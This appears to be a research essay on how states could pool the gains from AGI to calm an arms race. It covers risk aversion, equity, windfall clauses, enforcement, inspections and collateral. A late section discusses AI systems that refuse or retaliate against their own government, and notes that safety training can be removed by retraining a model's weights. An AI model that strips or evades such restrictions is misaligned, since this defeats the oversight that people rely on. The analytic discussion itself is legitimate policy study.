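Guaranteeing the loser 10% of the prize removes about three quarters of the motive to win for a state with logarithmic utility, but only a fifth for a risk-neutral state. Two risk-averse governments that are too confident of winning to accept equal shares could still slow their race considerably by guaranteeing the loser a smaller share. These figures assume that the winner honors the guarantee, but a state that plans to break the deal has as much reason to race as before.

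Without a pool, risk-averse states will not necessarily race less hard. In their 1995 study of contests, Stergios Skaperdas and Gan note that risk aversion can increase or reduce effort, depending on liability, including whether a losing state also forfeits what it spent trying to win.

Suppose a state can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by agreeing to give up part of the prize if it wins and nothing if it loses. A risk-neutral state would give up at most about 1,670 of the 10,000 units. A state with logarithmic utility would give up as much as about 7,850, because it cares much more about avoiding a loss that leaves it with one unit than about how much it keeps after winning.

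If the loser keeps 10 units minus whatever it spent on the race, the comparison reverses. The risk-neutral state would spend all 10 for the better odds, while the logarithmic state would spend at most about 8.2, since it needs something left in case it loses. A state that expects to lose everything if defeated is closer to the earlier case. Its caution would lead it to race harder, and a guaranteed share would remove the outcome it was racing to avoid.

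## What the shares would be claims on

The examples so far measure every share in units of resources. A treaty would have to name something that officials can count and that the winner's government can hand over. That government may own very little of the prize, because private companies develop most of the technology.

### What a government can pledge

Bostrom noted in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no national government had its own publicly known frontier AGI project. A government without such a project can pledge only what it can tax, buy or control.

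Suppose the whole prize of 10,000 units is company profits, and the winning state taxes them at 25%. It collects 2,500 units, but in a pool of five states with equal shares it owes the other four 8,000. To pay that from the tax, it would need a rate of at least 80%, and at 80% it would have to send all the revenue abroad.

A smaller pledge could still be worth making. If the winner divided only the 2,500 units of ordinary tax revenue among the other four states, each would get 625, and the winner's companies would keep 7,500. For a state with logarithmic utility and a 20% chance of winning, this arrangement is worth about 1,030 units before the race, compared with about 6 for racing without a deal and 2,000 for equal shares. The calculation assumes that a government values its companies' profits as much as its own revenue. The pledge would leave the winner's treasury with nothing from AGI.

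A government can also buy shares in the companies, but it has to pay for them out of its current wealth, and controlling the companies may cost less. Bostrom describes how the US government directs defence contractors that it doesn't own. It is their main customer, it decides who gets a security clearance and what they may share with foreigners, and it can order them to serve it first, in extreme cases at a price it sets. With powers like these, a government could promise its rivals that a company will supply them or won't build certain weapons, but it could not promise them the company's profits.

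| Possible claim | What officials would measure | When it pays | How the winner could shrink or withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company equity | Fraction of shares and votes | When the company pays dividends or the holder sells | Issue new shares, tax the profits, force foreigners to sell |
| Profits above a threshold | Yearly profit relative to world output | After a year above the threshold | Keep reported profits low |
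| Access to models or computing power | Use of a named model, or hours on a given number of chips | As soon as the system runs | Cut the connection or supply an older model |
| Resources in space | Fraction of sunlight, or of a planet or star | When someone can exploit them | Get there first and block others |
| Votes or vetoes | Voting weight and the majority required | From the start of the project | Build AGI outside the project |
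| Limits on military use | Forbidden weapons and deployments | For as long as the winner complies | Build in secret or adapt civilian AI |

### Equity and open global investment

Bostrom's proposal would spread the prize through the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI, investors anywhere could buy their shares, and governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model, and that this makes it more practical than a new international body, especially if AGI arrives soon.

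In his main example, a single listed company in the United States leads the field. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. All shares carry a right to profits, but some have 1 vote, some 10 and some 1,000. The company could reserve the shares with more votes for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

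A state's share of the votes could be much smaller than its share of the profits. Suppose a foreign state owns 20% of the shares, the founders own 1%, and other investors own the rest. If each of the founders' shares carries 1,000 votes and every other share carries one, the state receives 20% of the profits but casts less than 2% of the votes, while the founders cast 91%.

A stake in one company also pays only if that company succeeds. Suppose either an American company or a Chinese company will win the prize, with even odds. A state that owns 20% of both is sure of 2,000 units. A state that owns 20% of only one has an even chance of 2,000 units and is otherwise left with 1. If its utility is logarithmic, that gamble is worth about as much to it as a guaranteed 45 units. Open investment would therefore insure states well only if every likely winner took part. Bostrom does not choose between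 a version with one leading company and a version with several.

Investors have to buy their stakes, whereas members of a pool get theirs by promising the others a share of their own gains. The United States and China could come closer to a pool by swapping stakes in their leading companies, so that each would benefit if the other's companies succeeded. Each government would first have to acquire the shares it was offering or persuade its companies to issue them.

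A company can dilute its investors by issuing new shares to other people. If it doubles the number of shares, a 20% stake becomes 10%. The host government has more powerful ways to deprive investors of their returns, such as nationalising the company, taxing away its profits or forcing foreigners to sell. Bostrom wants governments to pledge not to do these things, ideally in laws and treaties. He also suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that those countries could seize them if the host broke its word.

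Such pledges would obstruct a pool that relied on taxes, because a state that has promised investors not to impose confiscatory taxes can't later take 80% of the profits to pay other states.

Nationalisation would let the host government pledge shares of the whole prize, but Bostrom objects that it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He estimates that the Gini coefficient is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership and would be 0.96 for an AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. A government that nationalised AGI and then paid out guaranteed shares would include more people, but they would depend on its promise instead of on established property law.

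Bostrom doesn't expect equity to persuade rivals to abandon their own AGI projects. Even if they trusted the United States to respect their shares, it might refuse to sell them its most capable systems and leave them behind militarily. He thinks foreign investment could make rivals race a little less urgently, and might be enough to dissuade them from racing if doing so clearly carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

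### Profits above a threshold

Companies could also promise part of their profits without giving anyone shares. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a pledge might work. What a company owes depends on its annual pre-tax profit, including that of its subsidiaries, as a percentage of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). The rates rise in steps, as in an income tax. The last column of the table shows the total a company would owe if its profit reached the top of each band.

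| Profit as a percentage of gross world product | Rate on profit within the band | Total owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0% of profit |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 47% |

In one example, a company earns 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when the world economy produces 268 trillion. It would owe about 488 billion, or nearly a tenth of its profit. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product that year and would have owed nothing.

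O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration, and they want the money to benefit humanity in general. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has been researching a related fund that would give everyone born on Earth a share. A pool of states would have to name its members as the recipients and set much higher rates. Under the illustrative rates, a company always gives up less than half of its profit, while the winner in a pool of five equal states gives up 80% of the prize.

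*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, points out two advantages the clause has over a tax. Supporters of the clause need to convince only individual companies, not political majorities, and the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue.

Signing is also cheap for a company that is unlikely to earn a windfall. The 2019 paper estimates the cost at about $650 million in present value for a company with a 1% chance of having to pay $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Directors could probably sign without breaching their duty to shareholders, because US courts judge such commitments by what directors could expect when they made them. The expected cost would rise steeply once a company saw a clear path to a windfall. However, in the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, companies rarely want to withdraw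 even after they learn one another's capabilities.

A company might try to escape its obligation by moving profits to a subsidiary, paying them out as dividends or selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause can cover a whole corporate group, that companies can't lawfully pay dividends out of money they owe, and that the price of any sale would count as profit. A company could also keep its profits low by investing more than it needs to. Its market value would be harder to hold down without upsetting shareholders, but an obligation based on that value might fall due in a year when the company made no profit.

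Another version of the clause would make the company issue new shares to the recipients once its profits passed a threshold. A company could also cap what each investor can earn and give away the rest, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it limited its first outside investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

None of these versions covers benefits of AGI that are never sold. A winning state could use AGI to run its ministries, factories and armed forces while its companies reported modest profits. A share of profits would therefore protect losing states well if the prize is mainly commercial, but poorly if it is mainly military.

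### Access, computing power and space

A state that lost the race might need the use of AGI more than it needed money. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three ways to spread the gains from AI across borders:

- **Resources for building AI**, such as computing power, data, skilled staff and information about training methods.
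- **Access to finished systems**, through applications, online interfaces or models that anyone can download.
- **Financial proceeds**, such as cash, equity in AI companies or a global development fund.

Much of their report concerns poorer countries, but they also suggest that leading states could use these benefits to discourage others from racing.

Online access can begin as soon as a system works, before anyone makes a profit. But recipients need electricity, devices and connections, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. The provider can also cut off access at any moment. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones, and a state that relied on a foreign AI system to run its hospitals and power grid would find it hard to resist that pressure.

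Computing power is harder to take back once the chips are in the recipient's country, and the recipient can use it to train new models or run existing ones. But chips wear out, and a promise of a fixed number of them would be worth less as the winner built more. If a state received 20% of the winner's computing power and the winner then expanded its total tenfold, the original chips would equal only 2% of the new total. A treaty could promise a percentage of each year's capacity, but inspectors would then need to know how much the winner had.

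Sharing technology can also restart the race that a pool was meant to calm. Dennis and colleagues note that in some models, sharing narrows the gap between the leader and a laggard, which can tempt the laggard to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out.

Some of the prize might consist of resources that are almost worthless today. Forethought imagines permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy and fractional titles to stars. It also suggests that great powers could make a more modest deal covering only certain kinds of resources. States might find it easier to divide space than Earth, because none would have to give up anything it already uses. But a state that lost the race might still fear for its territory, even if it was entitled to a fifth of the Sun's output.

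A claim in space has value only when someone can exploit it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly seize space resources and prevent others from doing the same. A state that lost the race and had no rockets would need the winner to collect energy for it, or at least to leave its share alone until it could get there. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, so they can't pledge territory there as they might pledge land, but they could promise to share what they extract.

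### Votes, vetoes and limits on force

States could share decisions about AGI as well as the income from it. A vote in a joint project has value from the first day, and a member can use it to defend its other claims. The project could weight votes by investment, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did.

The value of a vote depends on the majority a decision requires. If one member has 51% of the votes and a simple majority decides, a member with 20% can never change the result. If decisions need more than 80%, the same 20% is a veto. Under that rule, each of five equal members could stop an unsafe deployment, but could also block a safe one until the others offered it better terms.

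Votes in the project matter little if a member can build AGI outside it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the case for such a project depends mainly on it having a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

Limits on military use would give states security instead of income. A winner might promise to respect its rivals' borders, not to build certain weapons, or not to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Bostrom points out that an AGI not designed for war could still plan operations, control drones, carry out cyberattacks and speed up weapons research. A treaty might therefore have to limit how a state uses its most capable systems, which is harder for inspectors to observe from outside than its number of missiles.

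It might have to limit defences too. Forethought's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear weapons to keep both sides vulnerable and so make an attack less attractive.

### When the prize is rank

Equity, access and energy could make a losing state rich without giving it power over anyone else. Bostrom notes that many actors also care about their position relative to others. More resources can't satisfy all of them, because one state can rise in rank only if another falls.

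If a state's utility equals its fraction of all power, and a loser has none, then a guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of all power both have an expected utility of 0.2. Insurance therefore adds nothing. This holds only if every percentage point of power is equally valuable to the state. A state that was risk-averse about power would still prefer the guaranteed share.

Power may also be indivisible. If only a majority counts, a guaranteed 20% share is worth nothing, so a state with a 20% chance of winning should race rather than accept it. An even split between two states would also be worth nothing to either, because neither would have a majority.

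Most governments presumably want both resources and power. Suppose a state with a 20% chance of winning puts some weight on resources, with logarithmic utility, and the rest on having a majority. If we scale both so that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a guaranteed 2,000 units is worth 0.83 as resources and 0 as power. The state then prefers the guaranteed share as long as it puts less than about 76% of the weight on having a majority. For two powers with even odds and an even split, the limit is about 46%, so a strong desire for dominance is more likely to prevent a deal between two equal rivals.

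The conclusion reverses if each state mainly wants to stop anyone else from gaining a majority. If five states each held 20% of power, all of them would achieve this. In a race, only the winner would avoid domination, so each state would have a one-in-five chance.

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much these comparisons matter. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides because its partner would gain more and might become a more dangerous rival. He wrote the state's utility as

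U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is a positive number that increases with how much the state minds a gap between the two payoffs.

Suppose, for example, that V and W are the logarithmic utilities of two powers and that k is 1. At even odds, the smallest share that each power would accept rises from 1% of the prize to about 9.5%, because a small share now also means a large gap between the two. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would demand about 98% instead of 16%, while its rival would accept less than 1%. A deal is still possible, but the bargaining range is much narrower and shrinks towards a single split as k increases.

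Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem is serious mainly when two states face each other alone. If a deal brings one state 3 units and its partner 5, the first state falls 2 units behind. But if there are three other states that gain nothing, its four rivals gain only 1.25 units on average, less than its own 3. Snidal's argument supports a pool of several comparable states more than one between just the United States and China.

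Robert Powell offered a different explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). The states in his model care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gains more from cooperation may be able to use its advantage to attack. Cooperation breaks down if the gains from attacking would outweigh the losses from war. Otherwise, states can accept unequal gains. A decisive strategic advantage would let the winner use force with few losses, so by Powell's reasoning, states in the AGI race have reason to worry about unequal gains even if they don't care about rank itself.

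A deal could address this worry by guaranteeing security and sovereignty along with money. Bostrom suggests that governments could combine open investment with arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became dominant in AI, it might share some benefits with competing states to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive.

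Sovereignty is easier to share among states than rank, because every state can govern its own territory at the same time. A state that wants wealth and safety could get both from a deal that guarantees shares, but one that wants to rule its rivals would have to give up that aim to sign, and no amount of money or security would make up for it.

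## Whether the winner would honour the shares

Once a member of the pool had gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would owe the other states their shares, but they could not force it to hand them over. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state would benefit if others believed its promise, but everyone can see that it will later have a reason to break that promise.

States usually keep agreements partly to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions. Forethought points out that neither concern would matter much to a state that could take most of the world's resources by breaking its agreement. If the members expect the winner to do this, their shares are worth little from the start and give them little reason to slow down.

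### How promises hold without courts

Villagers in poor farming regions often insure one another without any contract. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, modelled two self-interested households that deal with each other repeatedly, and worked out the best insurance they could sustain. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, states the condition that every member must meet in every period:

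utility after paying now + value of staying in later ≥ utility of keeping everything now + value of going it alone later

In one of Kocherlakota's examples, a harvest of 1 unit goes entirely to one of two households each year, with even odds. Both have square-root utility and care half as much about each year as about the one before. Splitting every harvest evenly gives each household a total utility of 1.41. A household that receives the harvest and keeps it all gets 1 this year and an expected 0.5 from later years without sharing. That total of 1.5 is higher, so the household does better by leaving the arrangement.

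The even split would hold if the households valued each year at least 59% as much as the one before. The impatient households could still partly insure each other, because a lucky one would hand over as much as 36% of its harvest to stay in the arrangement. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), members who are patient enough eventually share all their risk, while less patient ones never do. Kocherlakota also finds that full sharing is easier to sustain when members are more risk-averse.

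In *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997) add direct penalties for breaking a promise, which might range from embarrassment in front of one's father to a broken leg. They find that models in which households could break their promises fit records from each of three villages in southern India better than a model of full insurance.

A permanent victory in the AGI race would remove the future from Kocherlakota's condition. The winner would never need the others' help again, so only a penalty could outweigh what it gained by keeping everything. For a state with logarithmic utility that had promised half of the prize, the condition becomes

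3.70 + penalty ≥ 4

Patience would no longer help either. Patient villagers keep contributing to a pool because they value the help they will receive later. But a patient winner would value the many years it could enjoy what it had seized, so a single penalty would matter less to it.

### What a leading state would risk

Until its victory is certain, a leading state has to gamble to get more than its share. Suppose one of two equal members is guaranteed 5,000 units and considers seizing everything, with a probability q of success. If a failed attempt leaves it with 1 unit and its utility is logarithmic, the attempt pays only if

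4 × q + 0 × (1 − q) > 3.70

so q has to exceed about 92.5%, the same odds at which a leader would refuse to sign an even split.

A risk-averse state therefore has reason to keep the deal until it is nearly certain to win. Once success is guaranteed, even the most cautious state prefers 10,000 units to 5,000. If AI progress raised a state's chance of winning from 80% to 99% within a few months, a deal that was stable at one inspection could be worthless to the other side by the next.

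A state with a smaller share has less to lose. In a pool of five equal members, each guaranteed 2,000 units, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 82.5%. The threshold also depends on what happens after a failed attempt, as the next table shows for a state guaranteed 5,000 units.

| Left after a failed attempt | Risk-neutral | √r | log r | −1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 70% | 92.5% | 99.99% |
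| 100 units | 49% | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| 2,500 units | 33% | 41% | 50% | 67% |
| 4,500 units | 9% | 11% | 13% | 18% |

A cautious state will hardly ever try to cheat if failure means ruin, but even a very cautious state will try with about a one in five chance of success if it would lose only a tenth of its share by failing. Risk aversion therefore does little to deter members from cheating when the pool punishes it lightly.

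A winner might also suspect that a rival will overtake it much later and treat it as it treated others. With logarithmic utility, a 7.5% chance of eventually ending up with 1 unit would be enough to make the winner keep its promise.

Reputation is a weaker restraint. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is a smaller promise than giving them half of the prize. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments would have few ways to retaliate. The winner might still prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but to keep to an even split, it would have to value that admiration at least as much as half of everything it could control.

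Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that look large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made rich and strong. They also describe a type shift problem. The leaders who sign may leave office or become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar worry about power within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should take complete control of the government, but people who later expected to belong to such a group would resist restrictions on it. If the group took control, the government that had promised shares to the other members of a pool would no longer exist.

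A state could bind its future leaders more tightly through its own laws, for example by requiring the legislature to approve any first strike. Such a law would need to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 bill in the US Congress covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a law with the same wording might miss such attacks.

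### How much trust a signer needs

A state that signs and slows down will be in a worse position if the deal collapses. Suppose it has an even chance of winning if it keeps racing, but only a 20% chance if it slows down and the deal then fails. Let h be the probability that the deal holds. With logarithmic utility, signing is better than racing if

h × 3.70 + (1 − h) × 0.2 × 4 > 2

The deal therefore needs at least a 41% chance of holding. The next table gives the required probability for other losses of position.

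| Chance of winning if the deal collapses | Required chance that the deal holds, log r | Required chance that the deal holds, √r |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Any |
| 40% | 19% | 33% |
| 20% | 41% | 60% |
| 0% | 54% | 71% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic, because a deal is likely to collapse once one side has won. In all of these cases, a risk-neutral state would sign only if the deal also made the race safer or cheaper.

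The top row assumes that a state whose deal has collapsed can keep the whole prize if it wins. A state that intended to keep its own promise regardless would need to trust its rival a little more. If signing did not slow it down, such a state should sign if it thought its rival was at least 8% likely to pay after winning, assuming logarithmic utility, or at least 42% likely, assuming square-root utility.

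A government would find it hard to tell whether its rival met even these modest standards. In many disputes, a state can show it is sincere by spending money that an insincere one would not. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when a decisive strategic advantage is at stake, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted. It would spend the same money, wait until it was strong enough and then break its word.

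But the members may not need much reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would abuse it. A government that gave each of these an even chance would see only a one-in-eight chance of all three. It might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would have to hold only until then.

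### Growing together under inspection

Forethought considers several ways to make a deal hold and thinks states could combine them. It is fairly unsure whether they would be enough, though more hopeful than not. One way is to prevent anyone from winning outright. The members would grow in proportion to their agreed shares and retaliate against any member that grew too fast. Each would then still have future cooperation to lose, as households in a village do.

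Forethought lists three requirements: members must be able to see one another's resources and capabilities, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and everyone must care enough about the future. SALT and START, the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, relied on the first, using satellites and on-site inspections.

The second requirement becomes harder to meet as growth speeds up. Suppose two states have 10 units each and their combined resources grow by 10% between inspections. A state that took all the growth for itself would have 12 units to its rival's 10. If their combined resources doubled between inspections, it would have 30 units to its rival's 10 and might never face consequences for taking them.

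The members also have to expect the arrangement to continue. If they knew which inspection would be the last, each could cheat after it without losing future cooperation, and so would have less reason to behave well before it. Ligon and colleagues note that households need only believe the arrangement might continue, and that direct penalties can also prevent this unravelling. A treaty that shared out the prize in instalments should therefore avoid a known final payment, or penalise cheating after it.

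The greatest danger to balanced growth is a secret breakout, in which a state builds a decisive capability before anyone notices. Forethought warns that the key technologies could be fairly easy to accumulate in secret. Patell and Guest say rivals would have to confirm both that a state's known AI systems were harmless and that it had no others. The second check might require them to track large amounts of computing power inside the country.

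Governments may refuse such inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would see both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by running on distinct hardware. That would help inspectors count weapons, but a state could still plan a breakout with a civilian system.

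Inspectors could deter cheating without finding every secret programme. If a cheat would be left with 1 unit when caught, a 10% chance of being caught would be enough to deter a state with logarithmic utility, even if its programme were certain to succeed if undetected. Deterring a state with square-root utility would take about a 30% chance. If a cheat lost only a tenth of its share when caught, inspectors would have to catch about 87% of such programmes to deter even the logarithmic state.

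The states might also disagree about who should inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is a draft treaty that would halt development instead of sharing its results, and it supports independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance. Neither country would have to rely on a neutral agency's findings, but each would still have to let the other inspect it.

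Tan proposes sharing the prize to prevent the last-minute sprint that inspections might provoke. But the promise of a share will deter a lagging state from sprinting only if that state expects the winner to honour it.

### Keeping each other vulnerable

Inspections are of little use unless someone can act on the findings. Forethought suggests that each side could leave the other a way to disable its most important capabilities. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 followed this logic. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed in 2025, applies the same logic to AI. A state that tried to break away would expect its rivals to disable its systems.

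The arrangement works only while both sides remain vulnerable. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences that the treaty prohibited. An AI leader might likewise move its systems underground, spread them across many sites or use AI to defend them. Even successful sabotage might not end the dispute. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that experts strongly disagree about whether a lagging state could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war.

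Nuclear weapons may provide some protection without a new treaty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed rival. Planners could not test a disarming strike or a perfect defence under real conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys, isolated networks and other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, no state could impose its will on a well-armed rival, and the loser would keep much more than 1 unit.

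Nuclear deterrence would protect a state's survival better than its share of the prize. A government could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but the same threat over an unpaid share would hardly be credible. If most of the prize lay in space or in the output of the winner's factories, the winner could keep it without invading another state.

A state that did not expect to be paid might attack before the leader could win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* observes that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It gives reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI, including that officials may dismiss the danger as science fiction. But it also suggests that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving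 at an explosive rate. A state that trusted its guarantee would have 5,000 units to lose by attacking, while one that did not expect to be paid would have only 1.

### Paying before anyone has won

The members could rely less on the winner's word by handing over assets early. One option is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that a state forfeits if it breaks the agreement. To deter a state that is certain to win, the forfeit must be worth at least as much as the share it would owe, which is 5,000 units in the two-power example. Each power has only 10 units today, and losing all of them would matter little to a state that had won the prize.

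Patell and Guest therefore look for assets that would keep their value. They mention prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant, but their main suggestion is computing power. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. If half of the winner's resources depended on such chips, cheating would leave it with about 5,000 units, no more than it would have by honouring the shares.

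The winner might take the chips by force, but it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. Patell and Guest also warn against returning collateral on a fixed date, because the state could wait until it had its assets back before breaking the agreement. Tan notes that a leader might rationally accept losing its collateral to gain total dominance.

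Instead of posting collateral, the members could give one another something that would still be useful after a defeat. A frontier AI model is a good candidate, because Goldstein and Salib point out that copying one costs almost nothing. Suppose such transfers meant that a loser kept 100 units instead of 1. A state with logarithmic utility that signed, slowed down and had only a 20% chance of winning after a collapse would then have an expected utility of

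0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4

This is more than the 2 it would expect from an even race without the deal, so it should sign even if it is sure the deal will collapse. The result depends on the winner being unable or unwilling to take the transfers back. A copy of last year's model might also be worth far less than 100 units against a rival that has this year's.

### Terms that come up for review

States could make the deal easier to keep by promising less at a time. A built-in review, like the Antarctic Treaty's, would limit how much each member had to trust the others before seeing whether they kept their promises.

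The drawback is that states would compete to strengthen their positions before the review. If the members expected to bargain by Nash's rule, a state that raised its odds of winning from 50% to 80% before the talks could raise its share from 50% to 78.5%. It would have a reason to save its best technology for the review and to neglect safety shortly beforehand. Forethought warns that the original deal might break down before it expired.

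The treaty could weaken this incentive by fixing the shares permanently and reviewing only the procedures, such as inspections and payment dates. It could also keep the old terms in force until all members agreed to new ones, so that a state that had pulled ahead could not improve its position just by refusing to negotiate. Neither rule would stop a state from leaving once it was strong enough, so a review has to take place while the members can still hurt one another.

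### AI systems that carry out the terms

A government that wins may want to break its promise, but its AI systems might refuse to help. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers describe how their AI systems should behave. A pool could use the same method to make a winner's systems transfer the promised shares.

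Forethought also considers AI systems that would retaliate against cheating even when retaliation no longer served the state that built them. It compares them to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the leadership had been killed, but expects the AI systems to retaliate in proportion to the offence. A state could also install a system that would damage that state's own assets if it cheated. To deter a state that was certain to win in a pool of two, the system would have to be able to destroy half of what the winner controlled.

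Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. Patell and Guest note that users already get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Inspectors would have to show that the state had not altered the approved model and was not running another in secret.

Even a perfectly obedient model could accidentally help its government cheat. It might design a new material or machine for peaceful purposes, and the army could then use it without any AI. It might also help to build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to work on any successor without the same restriction. This would be technically very difficult and would conflict with safety research that aims to keep AI systems open to correction. A mistake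 in the restriction could become permanent.

Restrictions on weapons might be simpler. Patell and Guest revive Eric Drexler's idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The locks on nuclear weapons already prevent unauthorised use by individual officers, but the military as a whole can still launch. An active shield would have to stop the government that owned it from striking first, which would protect other states without requiring the winner to pay them anything.

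### A joint enforcer or a joint laboratory

The members could build an enforcer together instead of trusting one another's machines. Forethought imagines an impartial military that is controlled by AI systems the United States and China jointly designed, and is strong enough to punish either country. Such a world police force has not been feasible before, because any force strong enough to be credible would itself be the greatest prize to capture. Forethought thinks AI control could in principle make the force tamper-proof and its motives easy to verify.

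An enforcer stronger than every state would require the same advances in controlling AI as the national systems, and an error would be more dangerous because nobody could overrule the enforcer. It would also have to grow stronger as its members did. If the United States and China each became ten times as strong while the enforcer's forces stayed the same, it could no longer punish either of them.

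Forethought suggests that states could also merge some of their functions until none could manage without the others, much as European Union members gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies. But that took decades, and two powers in an AGI race might have only a few years.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China combine two of their best AI companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory with the best staff and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it for each country. The two governments would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, because a country that could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran would gain little from having the same model.

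In a joint laboratory, both states would have the technology as soon as it exists, so neither would have to hand over half of a prize it already holds, as the winner would under a treaty. Goldstein and Salib argue that this arrangement would preserve the balance of power without giving up the benefits of AI.

They also identify the main weakness of simply promising to share models, which is that a state could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. The joint laboratory removes the advantage of doing so only while it stays ahead of every secret project. A member that ran such a project would start with everything the laboratory knew, so to pull ahead it might need only one more discovery and enough hidden chips to use it.

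## Who would join the pool

Even if every state trusted the winner to share the prize, they would still have to agree on who belongs to the pool. A new member takes some of the prize but also brings its own chance of winning, which lowers the risk that an outsider takes everything.

### Five states with unequal chances

Suppose five states have chances of 45%, 35%, 10%, 5% and 5%. With logarithmic utility, a state with probability p of winning values the race at 10^(4p) units. Racing alone is therefore worth about 63 units to the strongest state, 25 to the next, 2.5 to the state with a 10% chance and 1.6 to each of the other two. These add up to about 94 units, so a pool of all five would have a surplus of about 9,906.

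The two leaders could instead pool with each other and leave out the rest. If they split the prize evenly, each gets 5,000 units when either of them wins, which happens 80% of the time, and otherwise falls back to 1. The expected utility of this claim is

0.8 × log 5,000 + 0.2 × log 1 = 2.96

which makes it worth about 910 units to each leader. They will admit the others only if each of them ends up with more than that. This is easy to arrange, because a pool of all five could pay both leaders 910 and still have 8,180 units left. The leaders would even gain from equal shares for everyone, since a sure 2,000 units is better than a claim worth 910.

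The outsiders' position is much weaker if the leaders are further ahead. If the two leaders have a joint chance of winning of 98%, an even split between them is worth about 4,220 units to each, and the three outsiders together can get less than 1,600 units. The leaders would refuse equal shares for all five once their joint chance passed about 89%.

### What a small state can offer

The leaders will give a small state a share based on how much risk it removes by joining, and that share can be worth far more than the state's own chance at the prize. Suppose four of the five states have formed a pool with equal shares and left out one state with a 5% chance of winning, which is worth 1.6 units to that state. Each member's claim is worth about 1,690 units. If the last state joined, the pool would be certain of the prize, so the four could give the newcomer as much as 3,240 units, nearly a third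 of the prize, and be no worse off.

Every small state would therefore like to be the last to join. Forethought notes a similar problem in deals among many individuals, where anyone can hold out for better terms and coordination gets harder as the number of parties grows. The leaders could make holding out less effective by offering all the small states the same terms and starting the pool without any that refuse.

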